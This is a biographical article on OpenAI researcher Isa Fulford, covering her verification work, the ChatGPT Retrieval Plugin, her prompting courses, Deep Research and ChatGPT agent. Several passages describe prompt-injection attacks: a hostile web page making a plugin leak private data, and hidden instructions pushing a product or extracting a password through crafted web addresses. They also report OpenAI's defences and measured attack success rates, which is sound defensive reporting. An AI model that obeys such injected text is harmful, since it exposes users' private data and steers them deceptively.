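# Isa Fulford: Career, Teaching and Work on OpenAI's Deep Research and ChatGPT Agent

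## Education, early engineering work and first projects at OpenAI

Isa Fulford is a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. With a few colleagues, she started the project that became Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for minutes at a time and writes a cited report. She later helped lead the work on ChatGPT agent, which can also operate websites. Before these projects, she worked on software verification at Amazon, contributed to tools for developers and taught two online courses. Her career is notable mainly because she moved from helping people use OpenAI's models to training those models, at about the time the company was turning chatbots into systems that carry out long tasks. Most of the public information about her career comes from OpenAI, her own interviews and people with ties to her or the company.

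A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. After that first round of training, the model continues text whether or not the continuation helps the user. Fulford works on post-training, the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant or agent.

Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods of post-training. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. In a talk that OpenAI (2025) published, Fulford described how a model receives a problem, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and earns a reward if the answer is correct. If three of ten attempts at a sum are right, training strengthens the steps that led to those three. Nobody has to write out the correct method in advance. Fulford said that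 models learn habits this way, such as correcting their own errors, trying several strategies and breaking a problem into smaller parts.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser. For example, it might search, open a page, and search again if the page is useless. A chatbot that replies once from its training data is not an agent in this sense.

### Stanford and Amazon

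Fulford has a Bachelor of Science in Mathematical and Computational Science, with honours and distinction, and a Master of Science in Computer Science, both from Stanford. OpenAI's biography of her also lists a Mayfield Fellowship, a Stanford programme that teaches students how technology start-ups work, but gives no dates. *Isa Fulford*, a career profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, dates the fellowship to 2021–22. The profile has no named author and may be an automatic summary of a CV, so it deserves less trust than OpenAI's biography, but it is the only source for several details.

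Both sources list engineering jobs at Mem Labs, which makes a note-taking app, and at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Neither gives dates for the jobs or describes the work at Mem Labs. The Org gives more detail about the Amazon job, crediting Fulford with developing the company's "first unbounded proofs of memory safety".

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to use. In the C programming language, ensuring this is left to the programmer. If a program reserves 100 bytes for a message and 120 arrive, it can write the last 20 over whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the message can sometimes use it to take over the machine. Small devices are especially exposed. FreeRTOS (2020), a project that develops an operating system for such devices, explained that they lack some of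 the hardware protection of larger computers, so their security depends more on the operating system's code. Its engineers set out to prove the memory safety of the functions that take apart incoming network packets, because outsiders can choose what those packets contain.

Testing cannot settle the question, because each test tries only one input. Formal verification can determine whether code could ever violate a mathematical specification on any input that meets certain assumptions, as Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* explains. The result therefore depends heavily on those assumptions. Amazon's engineers have relied on CBMC, a checking program for C that explores every path through the code but may need a limit on the size of the input. Its documentation gives the example of assuming that no network packet is longer than 1,024 bytes.

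A short loop shows what the limit costs. Suppose that a program has received a packet of *n* bytes, has reserved a block of *n* bytes named `copy`, and now copies the packet into the block:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    copy[i] = packet[i];
```

C numbers the bytes of a block from 0, so the valid positions in a block of *n* bytes run from 0 to *n* − 1. To check the loop for packets of at most three bytes, a bounded checker writes the loop out three times. The program writes to position 0 if *n* is greater than 0, to position 1 if *n* is greater than 1, and to position 2 if *n* is greater than 2. The checker combines these cases into one logical formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for a value of *n* that would put a write outside the block. It finds none, so the loop is safe for packets of up to three bytes. The check doesn't establish whether the loop is safe for a packet of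 four bytes. Raising the limit to 1,024 covers more packets but makes the formula much larger, and packets above the new limit remain unchecked.

An unbounded proof uses induction instead, to show that *i* is always at least 0 and at most *n* when a pass begins. This is true before the first pass, when *i* is 0. Each pass goes ahead only if *i* is less than *n*, so the write lands on a valid position. Then *i* rises by one, which leaves it at most *n*, so the statement is still true when the next pass begins. Therefore, no pass can write outside the block for any *n*.

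The two kinds of proof give different results when a bug affects only packets larger than the limit. If the programmer had reserved 1,500 bytes for `copy` regardless of packet size, a check of packets up to 1,024 bytes would still pass, but a packet of 1,501 bytes would overflow the block. The inductive argument would fail for that version of the program because nothing in it keeps *i* below 1,500.

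Bounded proofs became routine at Amazon. In *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, Tuttle counted more than 800 memory safety proofs by over 20 AWS developers, with up to 6,000 proof checks a day as the code changed. Proofs for every input size would have been a real step further, but still in the same field. CBMC's developers told ETAPS (2025), a European body for software research conferences, that bounded checking is also the basic building block for unbounded proofs.

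It is plausible that Fulford worked on unbounded proofs, but the claim that hers were Amazon's first is harder to establish. Its only source is a career profile on The Org, and no known paper or public code repository credits her with the proofs. OpenAI's biography of her mentions only contributions to automated reasoning and verification for critical systems.

### Joining OpenAI

According to The Org, Fulford joined OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, are consistent with that date but do not confirm it. They list an Isabella Fulford, presumably the same person, under launch partners and product operations. She is not listed among the people who trained the model, including those who worked on reinforcement learning.

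Her current title, Member of Technical Staff, is OpenAI's general title for engineers and researchers, so it is a poor guide to her first role. The GPT-4 credit suggests that she worked on making the model available to outside companies, which is closer to the work of OpenAI's applied team (the engineers, designers and product staff who turn models into products) than to research.

### The ChatGPT Retrieval Plugin

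On March 23, 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. Until then, the model could draw only on its training data and could only produce text. A plugin's developer described a service in a short file. ChatGPT gave the model that description at the start of a conversation, and the model could call the service when a request needed it. Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram were among the companies that built the first plugins. OpenAI ran a web browser and a code interpreter itself, and released the code for a Retrieval Plugin, which developers could run on their own servers to let ChatGPT search their files, notes or emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists Fulford as a contributor.

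The Retrieval Plugin does most of its work before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into chunks, passages short enough to cover roughly one subject. It sends each chunk to an embedding model, which turns the text into a vector, or list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then stores the vectors and their source text in a vector database, which can quickly find the stored vectors nearest to a new one. Developers could choose from six such databases at launch.

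The same embedding model turns each question into a vector, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. Real vectors have more than a thousand numbers, but the ones in this example have two. An employee asks, "How long do I have to claim back a rail ticket?", which becomes the vector (0.8, 0.6). The company handbook contains three chunks. All the vectors here have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction.

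| Chunk of the handbook | Invented vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Submit train fares within 30 days of travel. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Book hotels through the travel desk. | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
| The office closes at 6 p.m. on Fridays. | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

The chunk about train fares is the closest match, although it contains neither "rail" nor "ticket". The plugin adds the best matches to the conversation, so ChatGPT can answer "30 days". Because the plugin matches text only by meaning, it will still retrieve the old rule if the handbook is out of date.

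This plugin was less risky than the others because it searched a database and had no effect on the outside world. OpenAI's main concerns were privacy and who had permission to see which documents. The basic procedure did not require an agent, since one search could supply the text for an answer. Deep Research would later make many searches, choosing each based on what it had already found.

It is unclear how much of the Retrieval Plugin's code Fulford wrote. OpenAI's announcement lists her among more than 50 contributors to the plugin launch, but it covers all the plugins together and does not give individual roles.

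Developers quickly showed interest in the project. According to Star History's *openai/chatgpt-retrieval-plugin*, it was the top trending Python project on the code-hosting site GitHub two days after the announcement, and by October 2026 it had about 21,300 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects. Stars indicate interest, but many of the people who gave them may never have run the software.

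Plugins did less well as a product. In June 2023 the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that he used ChatGPT's browsing and code interpreter modes every day but had not made a habit of using any outside company's plugin. He quoted Matt Rickard's observation that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. Willison also described a security demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which ChatGPT used a plugin to fetch a web page containing hostile instructions, and private data leaked as a result. This kind of attack, known as prompt injection, is a hazard for any system that reads web pages and can also take actions.

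OpenAI has since marked the plugin announcement as outdated. The Retrieval Plugin remained useful for a while after its original purpose ended. SourcePulse's *chatgpt-retrieval-plugin* describes it as a backend for custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job) and for developers' own applications. Work on the code has stopped, and Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* lists the last change in March 2024. In 2026 OpenAI was again using the word "plugins", now for connections between its products and workplace tools such as GitHub.

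### From applied work to research

Fulford also became a scout for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in 2023 according to The Org. Scouts look for promising start-ups on an investment firm's behalf. OpenAI's March 2025 biography of her lists this as a past role. Sequoia interviewed her about Deep Research in February and May 2025, and those interviews are among the fullest accounts of her work. However, they are friendly conversations with a firm she had worked with, and most of the information in them comes from her.

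Neither OpenAI's biography nor The Org's profile gives the date when Fulford moved into research. The best clue is the February interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, in which she said that "maybe around a year ago" she and her colleagues had decided to start training models on browsing tasks. That puts her in research by roughly early 2024. Her credits from March 2023 look like applied work, so she probably moved between those dates. OpenAI's contributor lists do not narrow the range further. *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that could take images as input, does not list her, but her absence from one project does not show which team she was on.

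## Teaching developers with DeepLearning.AI

In the spring of 2023, soon after the launch of the Retrieval Plugin, Fulford taught two short online courses with Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the course platform Coursera and founded the online AI school DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI made both courses in partnership with OpenAI. Ng's *Three New Courses!* (2023) dates *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* to April. DeepLearning.AI's course data list May 31 as the release date of *Building Systems with the ChatGPT API* (2023).

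The prompting course has nine videos and lasts an hour and a half, and the systems course has eleven and lasts an hour and three quarters. Both require only basic Python. They were for developers who wanted their programs to send requests to a model through OpenAI's API (application programming interface). Ng argued in *New course — ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* (2023) that plenty of people had shared tips for the ChatGPT website, but few had written for developers.

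Judging by remarks in a transcript of *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, Fulford taught the lessons on prompting guidelines, transforming text, expanding text and building a chatbot. Ng taught the lesson on improving a prompt by trial and error, and apparently the lessons on summarising and extracting information. By that division, Fulford taught for about 47 minutes and Ng for about 31. The course page for *Building Systems with the ChatGPT API* lists both instructors, but not which lessons each taught.

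Ng told viewers that a large part of Fulford's work had been teaching people to use language models in products. This fits her launch and product credits on GPT-4. Ng also thanked five other people at OpenAI, who had helped plan and vet the material, and three at DeepLearning.AI.

### Two principles for writing prompts

A prompt is the text a person or program sends to a model. Fulford organised her advice under two principles: write clear and specific instructions, and give the model time to think. She warned against confusing a clear prompt with a short one, because a longer prompt often supplies context the model would otherwise lack.

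Several tactics serve the first principle. Delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags, separate the instructions from the text they apply to. A developer can also specify the format of the reply, or tell the model what to do if the text doesn't fit the task. In one demonstration, Fulford told the model to rewrite any instructions in a text as numbered steps, or to reply "no steps provided" if it found none. The model turned a paragraph about making tea into steps, and replied "no steps provided" to a paragraph about a sunny day. Without that option, it might have made up steps.

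Few-shot prompting, which means giving a model examples to follow, is useful when a style is hard to describe. Fulford gave the model an exchange in which a child asks about patience and a grandparent replies in metaphors. When the child then asked about resilience, the model compared it to a tree that bends in the wind.

For the second principle, Fulford recommended listing the steps of a task in order. She had the model summarise a story in one sentence, translate the summary into French, list the names in it, and put the results into a structured format. The model followed the order but also translated the heading above the names, which could cause errors in a program that searched for the English word. She fixed this by also specifying the reply's layout.

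Her other tactic was to have the model solve a problem before judging someone else's answer. In her example, a student had calculated the first-year cost of a solar installation of *x* square feet. Maintenance cost $100,000 plus $10 per square foot, and the other costs came to $350 per square foot, so the total should have been 360*x* + 100,000. The student had used $100 per square foot instead of $10 for maintenance and got 450*x* + 100,000. When asked only whether the solution was correct, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted it. Fulford said she had made the same mistake when she skimmed it. When she told the model to work out its own solution and compare the two before giving a verdict, it found the error.

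The order matters because a model generates each word based on the words before it. If the verdict comes first, the model has no written calculation to base it on. Fulford's single demonstration can't show how often the tactic works, but Class Central's *For a Limited Time, OpenAI is Offering a Free ChatGPT Course* offers some further support. Its reviewer, Manoel Cortes Mendez, noted that Sal Khan had said the same approach "dramatically improved" Khan Academy's AI tutor.

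### A prompt for sorting reviews

The lesson on extracting information used a customer's review of a lamp. The prompt below follows the same plan with an invented review:

```text
Read the product review between the <review> tags and identify:
- product: what the customer bought
- brand: the company that made it, or "unknown"
- sentiment: "positive" or "negative"
- angry: true or false
Reply only with a JSON object that has these four keys.
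```

<review>
My Northlight desk lamp came with a cracked base. I wrote to
the company and had a new one in two days. Very happy with it.
</review>
```

A good reply would be:

```json
{"product": "desk lamp", "brand": "Northlight",
 "sentiment": "positive", "angry": false}
```

The tags mark where the review begins and ends, which matters more when a program inserts thousands of reviews into the same prompt. The list defines each piece of information, and the "unknown" option gives the model an alternative to guessing a brand. Limiting the sentiment to one of two words makes the replies easy to count. When Ng left out that limit, the model replied with a whole sentence. JSON is a standard format for labelled data, so a program can read the reply directly and, for example, alert staff whenever `angry` is true.

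The model's answers still vary somewhat. In the course, it once named the product "lamp with additional storage", although an earlier prompt had produced just "lamp". A shop that counted complaints by product name would treat those as two products. It could prevent this by giving the model a fixed list of products to choose from.

Ng contrasted this with the older method, in which developers collected examples, labelled them by hand and trained a separate model for each task. That could take weeks, while writing a prompt takes minutes. But developers could also use the labelled examples to measure errors, which they can't do with a prompt alone. Ng advised starting with one example, improving the prompt over several attempts, and testing mature applications on dozens of cases.

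### A customer's question in the systems course

The systems course dealt with tasks too complicated for one prompt. Its main project was a customer service assistant that split the work among several requests to a model when answering a question like "Why did you charge me $40 in May?"

The assistant first checks the message for safety by sending it to OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that flags content such as hate or violence. It can also use a separate prompt to detect prompt injection. This question passes both checks.

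A model then classifies the question. The course's prompt, which *Evaluating Classification Inputs for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces, lists four main categories: billing, technical support, account management and general inquiry. Each has subcategories, and the model labels this question "Billing" and "Explanation for charge".

Ordinary code can do the lookup without a model. It uses the label to decide which records to fetch, and finds that the customer's yearly plan renewed on May 3 for $40. The program then sends the question and this record to a model, which drafts an answer. The developer can have the model write out its reasoning first and mark where the reasoning ends, so the program can remove it before the customer sees the reply. *Notes on "Building Systems with the ChatGPT API"* calls this "inner monologue".

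Finally, the program checks the draft for harmful content and has a model judge whether it answers the question and agrees with the record. If it fails, the program can pass the question to a member of staff. In simplified code, the whole sequence looks like this:

```python
def reply(question, customer):
    if not is_safe(question):
        return refusal
    topic = classify(question)
    record = look_up(topic, customer)
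    draft = write_answer(question, record)
    if not passes_check(question, record, draft):
        return send_to_staff(question)
    return draft
```

The developer fixes the order of these steps before any customer writes in. The model chooses a label and writes the answer, but it can't decide to look elsewhere. If the $40 was for a second account under another email address, the program won't search for that account unless the developer has written a step for it. An agent could try another search. Fulford later argued for training models to choose such steps themselves.

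In 2023 developers had good reasons to fix the order of the prompts. The lesson *Chaining Prompts* compares a single long instruction to cooking a complex meal all at once instead of in stages. Each short prompt covers one job and includes only the instructions for it. This also saves money, since OpenAI charges by the token (a word or part of a word), and lets a developer test each step separately.

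A mistake in one step carries forward to the next. If the model mislabels the question, the program fetches the wrong record, and even a well-written answer will be useless. If classification, lookup and drafting each succeed 95% of the time, independently, all three succeed only about 86% of the time, which is one reason for the final check. About a third of the course's running time was spent on evaluation, which includes rerunning a saved set of questions after each change to check whether fixing the answer to one has made another answer worse.

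DeepLearning.AI released a course on LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, on the same day as the systems course. The LangChain course covered agents, which Ng described as "cutting-edge (and experimental)". Agents were already known, but Fulford and Ng taught the more dependable method in the systems course.

### Enrolment and reviews

Ng wrote that the prompting course had over 300,000 sign-ups in under a week, making it the fastest-growing course he had ever taught. The course was then new and free on DeepLearning.AI's own site. Coursera also offers it and counts enrolments separately. Its page for *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* shows 171,435 enrolments, and a somewhat older copy of its page for *Building Systems with the ChatGPT API* shows 51,856. Adding these figures would count some people more than once, and they don't measure how many people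 finished.

Cortes Mendez, who took the prompting course in two hours soon after its release, found it "easy to recommend". He thought the general guidelines, which Fulford taught, were the most useful part because they also applied to the ordinary ChatGPT website. Willison thought the course was mostly a very good introduction, but called its brief treatment of prompt injection very misleading.

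### Which advice has aged

The advice to give the model time to think is now the most dated. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which Fulford had to request in her prompt in the solar example. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers its 2025 models, advises developers not to tell such models to "think step by step", since this is unnecessary and can make results worse.

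*Prompting o1*, a lesson from a later OpenAI course on DeepLearning.AI's platform, shows the change. The instructor gave o1-mini a programming task with three reasoning steps to follow, and the model wrote a long explanation before the code. When the instructor removed the steps, it wrote only a brief description before the code.

The advice to use clear instructions and delimiters has lasted better, and OpenAI still recommended both for reasoning models. The advice on examples is less settled, as *Prompting o1* encourages developers to include one or two, while OpenAI's guide suggests trying without them first.

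By 2026 OpenAI was also discouraging developers from prescribing every step. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explained that older prompts often specified too much because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. The guide's customer service example begins, "Resolve the customer's issue end to end," then lists what a successful result must include and lets the model choose how to achieve it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* summarized the advice as starting again with the smallest prompt that does the job.

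Fixed sequences are still useful. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a returns system in which cheaper models collect the order details and the relevant policy, and o3-mini makes the decision. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* still advises giving the company's non-reasoning models more explicit instructions about how to do a task. The final check also remains in use, although OpenAI now encourages developers to give the model tools for checking its own work.

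Some of the technical settings are also out of date. Fulford recommended a temperature of zero for applications that need predictable replies. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must now remove the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning switched off, so the recommendation never applies to it.

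Fulford doesn't appear to have taught any further courses. Coursera lists only these two under her name, and by early 2024 she was training models to browse the web.

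## Starting and leading Deep Research

Deep Research grew out of OpenAI's early success with reasoning models. By early 2024 the company was using reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics, science and coding, where answers are fairly easy to check. In her March 2025 talk for OpenAI, Fulford recalled wondering whether the same methods would work on tasks closer to what users do every day, many of which involve browsing, combining information and analysing data. The researchers decided to train directly on these tasks rather than hope that skill at mathematics would carry over.

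Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* describes browsing as a good place to start because people in many professions do research online, and because an agent that can only read pages raises fewer safety problems than one that can take actions. Sequoia used an AI model to generate this summary from one of Fulford's talks.

Fulford built the first demo with Yash Patil and Thomas Dimson. They prompted existing models instead of training a new one, to show colleagues what the product might look like, and the demo helped win support inside the company. When Sequoia Capital asked in February 2025 whether the project had been her idea, Fulford said that "at first it was me and Yash Patil", then added Dimson, whom she called an amazing engineer.

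Zhiqing (Edward) Sun, a researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, worked on training the model, and Fulford praised his ability to improve any data set. Josh Tobin, who had worked at OpenAI in its early days, rejoined from his own start-up about six months before the Sequoia interview, in which he said the project's origin was "before my time".

Sequoia introduced Fulford and Tobin as the people who "lead the Deep Research product", though Fulford's formal title is Member of Technical Staff. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) credits Fulford and Sun as the two research leads and lists Tobin under leadership. Patil and Dimson appear further down, among the research and deployment contributors, so the credits don't reliably show who started the project. Together, the sources support calling Fulford a co-founder of the project and joint leader of its research.

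In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Fulford said the Deep Research team had "three or four" people for most of its existence. She was counting researchers. The launch credits list more than 150 people, plus everyone who contributed to o3, the reasoning model Deep Research was built on. A very small group could train Deep Research because hundreds of colleagues had already done supporting work or did it later, before release.

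### From a request to a cited report

If a user asks for a report on the best commuter bike, ChatGPT first asks clarifying questions, perhaps about budget and distance. At launch, these came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model. Fulford explained that people rarely give every detail in their first message, and a misunderstanding wastes a lot of time when the answer takes five to thirty minutes. Some users loved the questions, and others found them annoying.

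The request then goes to a version of o3 that Fulford's team had fine-tuned, or trained further, for browsing and data analysis. This model has two tools. The browser tool offers a few actions, such as searching, clicking a link and scrolling. The Python tool runs the model's code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. In one of Sun's examples, the model looked up the medal table for the Tokyo Olympics and then used code to calculate the share of medals that were gold.

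The model alternates between reasoning and using these tools. It writes a plan, runs a search, reads the results and decides what to look for next, sometimes over hundreds of steps. When it has enough information, it writes a report that cites specific passages in its sources. While the model works, a second model summarises the first one's reasoning for the user.

Sun showed how demanding this can be with a question from the training data. The task was to find the title of a paper presented at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, between 2018 and 2023. Its first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. The answer was "Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers".

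An ordinary search is unlikely to find this paper, because few web pages describe papers by the order of their authors' employers. Sun suggested collecting the conference's papers for those years, extracting the authors' names with code, and searching for where each author worked at the time. Researchers change jobs, so relying on an author's current home page could exclude the right paper. The model could also start with the rarest clue, the joint post at Google and Brown, and check the EMNLP papers of anyone who had held such a post, which would leave far fewer names to look up.

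Suppose the model makes four attempts at the question. In two, it starts working through every paper and gives up. In the third, it rejects the right paper because an author has since moved. In the fourth, it starts from the joint post and finds the title. Only the fourth attempt earns a reward, so training reinforces that sequence of searches and checks. After training on many different questions, the model may learn to start with the rarest clue. The question is useful for training because the answer is hard to find but quick to check.

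Reports are harder to grade because there is no single correct report. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a mixture of questions with known answers and open-ended tasks with rubrics, which list what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded the responses. For the commuter bike report, a rubric might require prices, weights and a source for each. Grading this way is less reliable than matching a title, because a grader that misses a false citation will reward it. Fulford said the team tried during training to make sure that citations were correct, but that the model could still make mistakes.

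### The case for end-to-end training

End-to-end training means training a model on whole tasks so that it learns which steps to take. In the customer service assistant from Fulford's 2023 course, by contrast, a developer fixed the order of the steps in advance. She argues that nobody can do this for research, because each search depends on what the previous one found. She told Sequoia Capital that she didn't think anyone could write a program as flexible as what the model learns through training.

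Tobin had tried the alternative at his start-up, where his team wrote an agent's overall logic and let language models make choices at certain points. This produced prototypes quickly, but they broke down in real use because the team couldn't foresee every situation. The models also often chose badly, since nobody had trained them to make those particular choices.

Fulford said a written sequence of steps still makes a lot of sense for a specific and predictable workflow. A company that checks thousands of near-identical invoices, for example, has little need for an agent that works out its own approach. Tobin also wanted people to write firm rules in code. He thought training was the wrong place for a rule that a model must never touch a certain database.

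The argument is persuasive, but Deep Research is not a clean test of it because the product combined end-to-end training with OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model and far more time than an ordinary chatbot takes. Fulford gave o3 much of the credit for Deep Research's analysis. A better test would give the same o3 model the same tools and time, but have it follow steps written by people. OpenAI's launch results don't include this comparison.

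Fulford also saw the project as a step towards AI that makes discoveries. OpenAI describes five stages of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. She placed Deep Research at the third stage and argued that a system must be able to synthesise existing knowledge before it can create new knowledge. Her example was that a person who can't summarise the existing work in a field can't do original research in it.

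This makes synthesis necessary but not sufficient for discovery. In February 2025 Fulford said that Deep Research could draw some new insights from what it read but was not yet making scientific discoveries. Later models have gone further. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, includes a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best figure of 240. The order of events fits Fulford's argument but doesn't show that training on browsing contributed to the proof.

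### Test results, then and now

The most widely quoted launch result came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test with more than 3,000 questions in over 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests, which made progress hard to measure. Specialists wrote the new questions to have clear answers that couldn't be found with a quick web search.

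Deep Research scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for o1 and 13.0% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. OpenAI noted that Deep Research had a browser and Python but listed no tools for the other models, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the training.

By September 2026 that score was far behind. OpenAI reported 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic. Small differences between such scores mean little because the conditions vary. OpenAI's table also lists the earlier Claude Fable 5 at 63.8%, while independent testing reported in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* put that model at 55.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a further upgrade to the model.

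GAIA, another public test, asks practical questions that can require browsing, interpreting images and using tools. It has three levels of difficulty. OpenAI reported these percentages of correct answers:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best system | 67.9 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 63.6 |
| Deep Research, one attempt | 74.3 | 69.1 | 47.6 | 67.4 |
| Deep Research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.7 | 73.2 | 58.0 | 72.6 |

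On a single attempt at GAIA, Deep Research led the previous best system by under four points. Taking the consensus answer from 64 attempts helped most at the hardest level, which suggests that the model could find the right answer there often but not reliably. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites to keep the model from looking them up. By late March 2025, Fulford said, other systems had set new high scores.

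OpenAI's internal evaluation was closer to the work Deep Research was meant to do. Specialists in fields such as law, finance and engineering judged whether its answers to expert-level tasks were satisfactory. They found that it could complete some tasks that would take a person hours. The pass rate rose as the model used its tools more. The pass rate was also more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need. Fulford concluded from this that different tasks are hard for models and for people. Outsiders can't rerun this evaluation as they can a public test, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in favorable results.

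BrowseComp tests the kind of search in Sun's example. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. The benchmark's creators confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research couldn't solve the questions. This made the test harder for those systems in particular, so their early scores could look worse than those of rivals not used in the selection. OpenAI has since reported scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which leave little room for improvement.

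### Errors, omissions and safety training

In her OpenAI talk, Fulford said that Deep Research could invent facts or draw wrong conclusions, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and sometimes misjudged how confident to be. It also sometimes cut a task short. If asked to research 50 things, it might cover only ten, because it could process only a limited amount of text at once. She later added that it didn't always work well for several research requests in one conversation.

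According to OpenAI, in a test for social bias, Deep Research chose the correct answer 95% of the time when a question had a clear one. Its accuracy fell to 63% on ambiguous questions, for which the correct response was "Unknown", because it was too willing to pick an answer that the evidence didn't support.

OpenAI also asked the model factual questions about people and found that it invented less than earlier models. Some of its apparent errors were correct. For example, when it listed a well-known person's children, the answer key was out of date. But these short questions don't measure whether each citation in a long report supports the sentence it follows, which matters more to someone relying on the report.

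Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, thought Deep Research was the best tool of its kind he had tried, but pointed out that readers can't easily notice when its searches miss a crucial detail. They can catch most invented facts by checking the references, but a report on a medicine could cite every sentence correctly and still omit a trial in which the medicine failed.

Reading the open web also exposes the model to prompt injection, in which text it reads contains hidden instructions. ChatGPT's plugins had the same problem. A hostile page might include instructions to recommend a certain product, or to reveal a password that the user had included in the request. OpenAI trained the model on examples of such attacks. In tests with text, between 1.5% and 4.0% of attacks worked before the safety measures, depending on the type, and at most 0.5% worked afterwards. Attacks that involved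 images succeeded up to 18.5% of the time before the measures, and the worst result afterwards was one success in 38 attempts.

These attacks were fairly simple, and OpenAI expected some real ones to be more advanced, so it added a restriction outside the model that prevented Deep Research from making up web addresses. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to put a password into an address and then collect the password when the model visited the page.

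Privacy was another concern, because an agent can gather details about someone that reveal little separately but a great deal together. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for sensitive personal information and blocked some material at the system level. On its scorecard for severe risks, OpenAI rated Deep Research "medium" in all four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Medium was the highest rating its rules allowed for a release.

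### Rollout and later changes

OpenAI launched Deep Research on February 2, 2025, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could make up to 100 requests. Users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got access three days later. On February 25, about three weeks after Pro subscribers began using it, OpenAI published its detailed safety results and extended the product to the $20 Plus plan, with ten requests a month.

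Fulford had not expected so many people to use Deep Research for coding. They asked it to find the latest documentation for a piece of software and write a script based on it. She was pleased to hear from doctors who had used it to search for clinical trials for their patients.

The main obstacle to wider access was the computing power each report required. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a version that was cheaper to run, based on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Free users got five requests a month, Plus subscribers 25 and Pro subscribers 250. The cheaper version took over once paying users had used up their requests for the full version. No Priors' *Inside Deep Research with Isa Fulford* (2025), a podcast episode released the same day as the cheaper version, announced the free access for users in the United States.

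Fulford said the standard version of o3 was good at searching because OpenAI had trained it with the tools and browsing data developed for Deep Research, Inference by Sequoia reported. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which let users combine this kind of research with a visual browser.

An audience member from NASA asked at Fulford's March 2025 talk whether Deep Research could search only Google Scholar. She answered that the model tried to keep to the sources a user named but didn't always succeed, and that she would love to support this in future. In February 2026 OpenAI let users restrict searches to sites they trusted, connect private data sources, and interrupt the research to redirect it. By then Deep Research ran on a model based on GPT-5.2 instead of the version of o3 that Fulford's team had trained.

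## ChatGPT agent and later work

Deep Research could read many web pages but couldn't fill in forms on them. Operator, which OpenAI had launched in January 2025, about two weeks before Deep Research, could shop or make bookings by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical browser. Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, told Sequoia Capital in July 2025 that it was less good at reading long articles.

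Fulford said that one of the biggest requests for Deep Research was access to paywalled sources, which Operator could reach. A member of Chu's team analysed requests to Operator and found that many were for research, such as looking into a trip and then booking it. The two teams decided to build one agent that could do both. OpenAI released it as ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025.

### The merged team

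Each product had a research team and an applied team, and OpenAI effectively merged all four. Fulford and Edward Sun had been among the three or four researchers on Deep Research, and Chu came from a team of about six to eight that trained models to use computers. Yash Kumar led the engineers, product staff and designers on the applied side. The divisions were loose. Sun said applied engineers helped train the model and researchers helped deploy it.

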